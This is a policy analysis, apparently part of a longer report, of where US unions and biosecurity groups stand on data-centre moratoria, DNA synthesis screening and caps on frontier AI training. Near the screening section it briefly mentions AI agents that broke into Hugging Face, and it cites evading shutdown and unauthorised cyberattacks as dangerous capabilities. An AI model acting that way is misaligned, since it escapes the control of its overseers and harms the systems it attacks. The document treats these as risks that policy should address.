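On 29 July 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee held a hearing on AI and work. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026) lists five witnesses, none of whom represented a union: the head of an Indianapolis workforce group, the head of a Better Business Bureau in Colorado, the director of an Indiana business research centre, a labour economist and a researcher on hiring.

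Most of the witnesses played down the risk of mass unemployment. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Ken Clark of the Indianapolis group said AI was reshaping far more jobs than it was replacing, and that the greater risk was to the early-career jobs where people gain experience.

Heck (2026), in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work*, explains how that could happen without layoffs. His organisation, which promotes hiring by skill instead of by degree, analysed 130 million job moves over ten years. It identified what it calls gateway jobs, such as customer service, which people enter from low-paid work and leave for better-paid work. A customer service representative learns to calm angry callers by dealing with them. If software takes the difficult calls, she keeps her job but never learns the skill that the next employer would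 have paid for, and she may not find out for years.

The proposed remedies were information and help for workers. Banks, the Republican chairman, and John Hickenlooper, the senior Democrat, promoted their AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) supported the bill and asked for benefits that people keep when they change jobs. She also wanted fairer tax treatment of staff training, because a business can deduct the full cost of a machine at once but the tax break for training stops at $5,250 per employee. Heck wanted governments to drop needless degree requirements and to test retraining schemes before expanding them. Roll Call mentions no witness who asked for or opposed a limit on training AI models.

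Carlos Aramayo, president of a local branch of the hospitality union UNITE HERE, did testify at an earlier hearing, before the full Senate committee in October 2025. ACTE's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (2025) reports that the discussion of work centred on planning for the changes AI was already causing. In February 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and workplace safety. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) lists the witnesses as three people from business and Doug Parker of the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

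Only one of the 14 witnesses was a union officer, so silence about training caps at these hearings is poor evidence of what unions think. The committees chose the witnesses and the subjects, and someone invited to discuss workplace safety has little reason to bring up the size of training runs.

### Rules on how employers use AI

The AFL-CIO is the country's largest union federation, with 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that the federation's president, Liz Shuler, described AI in April 2026 as the biggest threat to working people in their lifetime. Her remedies are milder than that description suggests. She wants limits on surveillance, protection against discrimination by algorithms, and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI. Congress has not acted, so the federation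 is pursuing these through state laws and collective bargaining. Shuler said the federation was not trying to block AI, according to Hsu's *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*.

The AFL-CIO also surveyed more than 1,200 workers. Ninety-five per cent wanted a person to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94 per cent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7 per cent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. These are large majorities for rules on how AI is used, but none of the published results concerns whether developers should stop building more capable models, so they don't show whether members would support a cap.

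Some unions have campaigned over specific automated systems. The Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, want every robotaxi and autonomous truck to carry a human "safety operator" (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). The chief executive of Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, responds that trucking is dangerous work and that the union's campaign is misguided. National Nurses United has protested against hospital software that calculates how many hours of nursing a patient needs and automates shift handovers. Hsu reports that the nurses have made some hospitals negotiate over these systems but have not been able to stop their use.

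A pause on frontier training would do little for either union in the short run. The hospital software already exists, and driving software is a specialised product that its makers could probably improve without a frontier-sized training run. A union with these complaints could reasonably be indifferent to a training cap.

### Two contracts that limit use

The best-known union victories over automation also restrict how employers may use a technology. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days. The next February its members ratified a contract that runs until 2030. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment and lets port employers introduce partly automated equipment only with job guarantees. Manufacturers can still develop better automated cranes, but the ports can't use them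 to run terminals without dockworkers.

Screenwriters struck for much longer, 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, a studio can't treat an AI program as a writer or use its output to reduce a writer's credit. It also can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The only part of the contract that bears on training is a clause in which the Writers Guild reserved the right to argue that companies may not train models on its members' scripts. Even if the guild won that argument, the win would restrict a model's training data, not its size or ability.

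These precedents are weaker evidence of what unions want than they seem, because American labour law largely determines what a contract can cover. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. A union and an employer generally may not agree that the employer will stop doing business with another company. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967), the Supreme Court let carpenters refuse to hang factory-finished doors because they were preserving their own work on the building site, not targeting the door makers. By the same reasoning, nurses can bargain to keep software from making decisions about patients. But they could not strike against a hospital to make OpenAI cancel a training run, so unions that want a limit on training have to ask legislators for it.

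### The construction unions

Some unions gain from the growth of AI. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction has more than quadrupled since 2020. An industry survey estimates that union labour does about a third of this work, three times its share of construction generally. North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation of construction unions, had record membership in 2025. In April 2026 it signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a campus in Michigan, part of their Stargate programme. About 700 union members were already working on the site.

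In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its members, about 900,000 people, to lobby Congress against any ban on data-centre construction. Critics say such jobs disappear once the building is finished. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the union, told Hsu that the union has contracts for years ahead and that its members will spend years after that upgrading the equipment. He has an interest in saying so, but companies replace AI chips every few years, which gives electricians more work than they would have in most finished buildings.

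The electricians and plumbers have since gone further by forming the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone. Bomey describes it as a partnership to fight moratoria on data-centre construction. This is the clearest case of organised labour opposing a limit on AI, and it is probably much of the reason people believe labour opposes caps.

But the construction unions' campaign has so far been about construction bans, not training caps. Under a training cap, developers would still need data centres to answer users' questions, though they would probably order fewer of the very largest if they could not use them for larger training runs. Nobody has a good estimate of how many fewer. The unions might well oppose a cap because of the possible loss of work, and OpenAI, which a cap would bind directly, could now easily ask them to.

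### Unions that have supported limits

Other unions have taken the opposite side on data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on building them. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among the bill's supporters. The nurses are therefore bargaining over the use of AI while also supporting a limit on the data centres it runs on.

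A few labour organisations have endorsed something closer to a pause. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did campaign groups such as Pause AI. The declaration, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also opposes systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. A law enacting these two principles could stop a frontier training run, depending on how it defined superintelligence.

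The signatures are evidence that labour doesn't oppose limits on development, but they aren't strong evidence of a commitment to them. The declaration contains 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, including labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. An actors' union might sign mainly for the labels. The Tech Institute's signature also doesn't commit the whole federation.

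In the spring, Shuler appeared with Sanders and the presidents of the auto workers' and teachers' unions, and called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* presents the event as a renewal of Sanders's call for a pause, but the union leaders it quotes ask for protection and a fair share of the profits. According to the article, the teachers' union had received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but its president still took part in the event and the union's name is on the declaration.

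No union seems to have backed or campaigned against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI directly. The sponsors' release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, names no union, and the supporters in the Los Angeles Times report are AI companies' employees and outside experts.

| Union or federation | Main aim on AI | Data-centre moratorium | Limit on developing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
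| Electrical workers, plumbers | Construction work | Oppose | No known position |
| AFL-CIO | Rules for employers | No known position | None as a federation; its Tech Institute signed the declaration |
| Teamsters | Human operators in vehicles | No known position | No known position |
| National Nurses United | A say over hospital software | Supports | No known position |
| University professors, flight attendants | Not reported | Support | No known position |
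| Teachers (AFT), actors | Human control of AI | No known position | Signed the declaration |

On this record, some unions oppose a measure related to training caps, others support it, and most have said nothing about training, so it is wrong to say that labour in general opposes caps. The AFL-CIO has good reason to avoid the argument about moratoria because the electricians and the nurses both belong to it. Rules on surveillance and dismissal harm neither union, so the federation can pursue them without causing a dispute.

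### Data-centre moratoria as an indirect cap

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The draft U.S. Senate text covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any other site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

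The draft would ban upgrades as well as new construction. If a company could still replace old chips in an existing building, and each new generation did twice the work for the same electricity, computing power could double without any new sites. The ban would prevent this if "upgrade" covers replacement chips, but the draft doesn't define the term, so a court might have to decide.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and protection for electricity bills and the environment. Future data centres would also have to create union jobs, with prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships. That last condition may not attract the electricians, because it offers them better terms on later projects in return for no projects now, and the wait could be long. A later law would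 have to end the moratorium expressly, so 41 senators could keep it in place by filibuster. The displacement condition would also be hard to meet, since opponents of lifting the moratorium could argue that no policy had achieved it.

State governments have acted sooner than Congress. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, which lasts one year. Texas paused new connections to its grid during an audit. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* reports that Oregon halted state permits. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). These measures are shorter and narrower than the federal bill.

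### The local votes of 2026

Supporters of a moratorium can point to 46 wins in the 47 local votes on data-centre measures held in 2026 up to 4 November. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, takes this total from the election site Ballotpedia. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 measures and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Common Dreams reports six earlier votes, all for limits, which brings the total to 46 of 47. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra stage of review. Other outlets' totals differ slightly because they counted on different days and included different measures.

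The total is sound, but not all the measures it counts are moratoria. Many set a size limit, typically 25 megawatts, some last only 180 days, and others give residents a vote on large projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one of the stricter measures, a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

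In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77 per cent of them for restrictions. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the more than 100 million people who usually vote in midterm elections. The places that voted were not typical either, since towns where nobody objected held no vote. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents got their measure onto the ballot after a company proposed a $900 million data centre in the town. They gathered 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed. The results show that a data centre is very unpopular where neighbours have organised against it, but they are not much of a guide to opinion on AI training.

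### Why a local ban may only move the computers

A local ban can stop a project. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78 per cent of voters supported a 25-megawatt limit that blocked a $2 billion Amazon data centre, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. The effect on the world's computing power depends on whether Amazon builds elsewhere. The company has time to find another site, because construction was not due to begin until 2028.

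Frontier training can move more easily than most industries because a training run can take place wherever there is enough electricity and a fast network connection. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 25-megawatt site can power around 12,500 chips, an eighth of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. The limit therefore rules out a run of that size at Sunbury, but the developer needs only one suitable site elsewhere.

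Suppose that places with bans would have received a share s of all planned computing capacity, and that a share m of the blocked capacity moves somewhere else. Then

reduction in new capacity = s × (1 − m)

If bans cover 20 per cent of planned capacity and four-fifths of it moves elsewhere, the total falls by only 4 per cent. But the effect grows faster than the number of bans, because each ban also leaves fewer places to move to. If bans covered 70 per cent and the remaining places had power for only a quarter of what was displaced, the total would fall by more than half. Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support moratoria, and estimate that these would threaten 41 per cent of the data centres awaiting construction. If all six kept their promises at once, companies would find it much harder to move than Amazon will after losing one town in Ohio.

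They could still go abroad. To prevent this, the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. State and local governments cannot ban such exports.

A shortage of computing power does not necessarily reduce training in proportion. A developer with a million chips might use 300,000 for training and the rest to serve customers. If a moratorium stopped it from adding chips, it could still double the number used for training by taking 300,000 away from customers. The developer would lose a lot of revenue and might prefer not to do this, but a moratorium would leave it that choice, while a training cap would not.

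Bans can also help companies that already have computing capacity. National Law Review expects existing sites to become more valuable and command higher rents as new ones become harder to build, and notes that state law often protects projects that have already been approved. The largest developers have the most capacity, so a patchwork of local bans might slow their smaller rivals more.

### Whether job losses would change the unions' position

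Labour's attitude could shift if AI began eliminating jobs on a large scale. Unions that now ask for a say in how employers use AI may decide that this doesn't help members who have been dismissed. The evidence so far doesn't show job losses on that scale.

Palagashvili's review of the research to July 2026 finds no broad loss of employment from AI. In one large survey, more than 95 per cent of firms using AI reported no change in their total employment. In the same study, 44 per cent used it to help workers with tasks and 10 per cent used it to replace tasks. These are shares of firms, not jobs, so heavy cuts at a few large employers could leave the 95 per cent figure almost unchanged. But studies of total employment and of pay at firms that adopted AI also find little effect.

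Young people are the exception. Two studies, based partly on company payroll records, find that workers aged 22 to 25 have had more trouble getting into the occupations most exposed to AI. Neither finds a broad rise in unemployment among workers in those occupations.

AI may not be the main cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and young workers in less exposed jobs have been doing badly too. Some of the missing employees may also be working for themselves, which payroll records don't capture. Palagashvili finds that solo self-employment rose by 20 per cent in the ten most exposed occupations from 2022–2023 to 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. She can't tell whether these people became self-employed because they saw an opportunity or because they couldn't find a job.

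Shuler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 per cent of American workers within ten years. That is 11 to 12 million people, or a little over a million a year. American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year, so losses spread evenly over the decade might be hard to notice in the statistics. If the same number of people lost their jobs within two years, and most of them worked in a few occupations, it would be a political emergency.

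Much would then depend on who lost their jobs. About 10 per cent of American workers belong to a union, but only about 6 per cent of those in the private sector do. Palagashvili classes professional services, information, finance and education as the exposed industries. Only education is heavily unionised, and the teachers' union has already signed the declaration against superintelligence. A wave of layoffs among young analysts and programmers would frighten many voters, but most unions would lose few members. The electricians might be busier than ever, so the job losses could deepen the split between unions instead of ending it.

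A pause is also a slow remedy for layoffs. Suppose existing models can do 30 per cent of the tasks in an occupation, and employers have so far automated 10 per cent. If training stopped tomorrow, employers could still automate the other 20. A union in that position would probably ask first for limits on dismissals or on the use of AI, as the dockworkers and screenwriters did. The argument for a pause is stronger if new models are widening the range of automatable tasks faster than people can retrain, because limits on existing uses would then be out of date almost as soon as a union won them.

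Unions would also need to show that AI was responsible, and the statistics are not yet good enough. The share of firms reporting AI use went from 10 to 17 per cent when the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. The PREPARE Act's disclosure rule for mass layoffs would give unions better evidence, but employers could often say, truthfully or not, that they cut the jobs for another reason.

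## What biosecurity groups want and where they stand on limits

Biosecurity specialists try to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. They have good reason to worry about frontier models, since a model that can guide a student through difficult laboratory work could also guide a terrorist. Yet in 2026 many of their leading organisations promoted a law on synthesis screening, which would require sellers of made-to-order DNA to check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, but would not restrict AI.

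### How synthesis screening works

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence, the letters that represent its building blocks, to a supplier that makes the DNA and ships it to them. Some laboratories instead make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

A DNA supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the material. If nothing looks wrong, it fills the order. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may question the customer. The supplier fills the order if the customer has a good explanation, as a vaccine laboratory might. Otherwise, it refuses the order and may tell the authorities. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*,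 which is US health department guidance, also recommends that everyone involved record transfers of sequences of concern so that investigators can trace them later.

The customer check is necessary because nearly all flagged orders are legitimate. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a criminal, and its software flags that order along with 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. Its staff must then find the criminal's order among about 1,000 flagged ones. They can't identify it from the sequences alone, because researchers who develop vaccines and tests order parts of the same pathogens.

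### Who has to screen

Companies began screening nucleic acid orders without a law requiring it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 several suppliers formed a consortium with common voluntary safeguards.

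The federal government later used its research budget to extend the practice. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), anyone with a federal research grant would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. Suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's official notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

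The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers with simulated attacks, instead of letting suppliers simply declare that they screen. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and new benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

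The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and even then it will bind only people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers with both kinds of customer might decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for it.

Biosecurity experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which draws on an article in *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST had the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United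 States and that synthesis isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

Only Congress can extend gene synthesis screening requirements to the private market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would order the commerce secretary to write binding rules. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The sponsors say in their announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), that suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece, adds that the duty would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and simulated attacks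 to check compliance. It also describes two other screening bills, one of which would only have NIST write technical standards.

None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the Senate bill with a House one and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January. Like a pause, screening needs 60 votes in the Senate, but its lead sponsor is a conservative Republican. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support, and a series of biosecurity incidents. The obstacles she lists include congressional gridlock and the risk that companies will capture their regulator. She also thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty.

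### Who supports the screening law

The broadest statement of support is *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of 4 June 2026 that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise. Its 69 main signatories include Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, the heads of several DNA companies, former national-security officials, and the directors of the main health-security organisations. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Tristan Harris, who has warned about AI for years, also signed.

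The letter could attract all of them because signing it required so little agreement about AI. It says that the evidence on present dangers is mixed and that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of the technology. It doesn't mention training caps, but this tells us almost nothing about what each signatory thinks of them, because some of the prominent signatories would not have signed a letter that took a position on caps.

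The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Cotton–Klobuchar bill for setting practical standards that many leading biotechnology companies already meet. Its director, Tom Inglesby, has gone further than screening. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article he co-wrote in *Science*, called for compulsory safety tests of advanced biological models, which are AI systems trained on data such as genetic sequences. The tests would apply to models that used very large amounts of computing power or especially sensitive data. This would regulate some training runs, but mostly small, specialised ones.

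The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up and which includes several members of Congress, wants the United States to stay ahead of China in biotechnology. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) say in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the commission's recommendations partly inspired the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. The commission also promoted the June letter in its newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Its concern about biological data is theft. In September it announced two bills under which the federal cybersecurity agency would protect genetic databases and biomanufacturing sites from attackers, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Neither bill would stop an American company from training a model on the data, and the commission's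 main report, published in 2025, recommended making high-quality biological data easier for American researchers to find and use.

DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law requiring screening. Screening costs money, and NTI notes that responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip it. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage. The scientists who buy the DNA also seem content, since the EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, told the government that it strongly supports verifiable screening. Neither group has an obvious interest in a training cap, and suppliers will sell more DNA if AI helps scientists design more molecules.

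| Group | Screening law | Testing of AI models | Biological data | Limits on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Supports | Its director wants compulsory tests of advanced biological models | Its director wants extra scrutiny of models trained on sensitive data | No known position |
| NSCEB | Supports | No known position | Protect it from theft and make it easier to use | No known position |
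| DNA companies | Leading suppliers support | No known position | No known position | No known position |
| AI laboratories | Chief executives signed the letter | Anthropic wants compulsory tests | OpenAI has filtered hazardous biology from some training data | Amodei rejects a pause; he and OpenAI propose thresholds |

"No known position" means that a group has been silent, which might reflect indifference, internal disagreement or a decision to use its influence on other issues. Silence isn't opposition, and these groups are much weaker evidence than the construction unions that potential allies oppose caps. In the table, only a developer clearly rejects a pause.

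### Why specialists prefer to control the material

A design for a virus is information, and anyone who has it can copy it for free. To turn it into something that can infect people, an attacker needs physical material that relatively few companies sell. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by three staff members of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint for this reason. Checking orders for synthetic DNA also works whether the attacker got the design from a chatbot, a textbook or a university education. A training cap would do nothing about textbooks, university education or models that people have already downloaded.

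Screening also burdens legitimate users very little. It delays a small share of DNA orders, whereas a cap on AI training would delay every use of the next model, including uses in medicine, to prevent a few malicious ones.

The limits of this approach are easier to see with a simple model. Let a be the number of people with both the wish and the ability to make a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and s the share of their orders that suppliers stop. The danger is then roughly proportional to

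a × (1 − s)

If AI increases the number of capable attackers, suppliers can hold the danger steady only by cutting the share of dangerous orders that get through by the same factor. If they stop half of those orders now, they will have to stop 83 per cent if AI triples the number of attackers, and 95 per cent if it raises the number tenfold. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 per cent of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If we treat the second figure as the chance that a supplier that screens will catch a dangerous order, meeting these goals would stop about 72 per cent of dangerous orders sent to random suppliers. Attackers don't choose suppliers at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

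Screening can offset a moderate increase in the number of capable attackers much more easily than a very large one. A cap on frontier training might keep that number from growing further. Someone who expects each new generation of models to multiply the number of capable attackers several times over therefore has a reason to want both screening and a cap.

People who fear loss of control have a stronger objection, which is that DNA screening does nothing to keep an AI system under control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only computers, so screening would not have stopped them. Screening does protect against one thing an uncontrolled system might do, because a system trying to make a pathogen would still have to get the material from somewhere. Biosecurity groups can fairly reply that nobody designed screening to control AI systems, but that means their favourite policy doesn't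 answer the main argument for a pause.

### What the novice trial found

It is uncertain how much the risk has grown so far. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But answering questions is a different skill from growing cells, and scientists have long argued that laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that people gain only by doing it.

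Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques.

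| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the group with AI did worse by one person, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

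The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but it could not have ruled out a smaller one that would still be worrying. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13 per cent, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The team's own account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could have swung the headline result. It also explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so small gains compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each task by a quarter, and the tasks were independent, the completion rate would nearly double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

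The reasons participants failed matter for any forecast, because a better model would correct wrong advice but a beginner's lack of manual skill would remain a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

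Models have improved a good deal since then, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. Most of what is known about the newer models comes from their developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The first claim is more credible, since Anthropic had a commercial interest only in the second. Neither is much evidence about beginners, because a well-resourced attacker can hire people who already know how to grow cells.

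### From a biological threshold to a halt

A biological capability threshold could stop a training run without a cap on its size, if evaluators tested the model during training and not only before release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. At "High", a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could, for example, enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development, so only this threshold could interrupt training.

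The thresholds have so far led to safeguards instead of halts. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its first biological threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High. Both companies added filters and tightened security. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, writes in his November essay that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

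Biological risks are relatively easy to filter, which makes them a weak trigger for a general pause. A developer can block questions about pathogens without changing the rest of the model, or remove some of the relevant material from the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for their model of genetic sequences, released in 2025. A developer facing a biological threshold would nearly always choose one of these filters over stopping a training run worth billions of dollars. The trigger would work better for downloadable models, because users can remove their filters.

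A legislator would also have to decide what evidence should trigger a halt. A law triggered by a high score on a virology test would have stopped developers in early 2025, while one that required a clear result from a laboratory trial would not have been triggered by the trial of 153 novices. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. A workable law would probably have to rely on test scores, even though it would sometimes halt a model that would not have helped anyone cause harm.

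Biden's 2023 reporting rule set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. A halt based on that threshold would affect specialised biology models but not the frontier companies' main training runs, so it would not be a coordinated pause in frontier AI.

The main pause bill puts little emphasis on biology. In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar give evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities, but don't mention pathogens. Casar has separately included help with designing biological weapons among the warning signs that the bill would ban. Adding that to the summary might interest more biosecurity specialists.

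### The gain-of-function pause of 2014–2017

Biosecurity also has a history of stopping dangerous research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They said the work would help the world recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics said the altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start the pandemic that the research was meant to prevent.

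Flu researchers paused voluntarily for about a year from January 2012 and then resumed. A run of accidents in the summer of 2014 changed the government's position. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff at a federal laboratory near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to believe that the best laboratories don't make mistakes.

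In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was a leading member. Other scientists, many of them virologists, formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which argued that such work was already safe and was essential to understanding disease. In October the White House largely sided with the Cambridge group and stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers with existing federal funding or non-federal funding to pause voluntarily.

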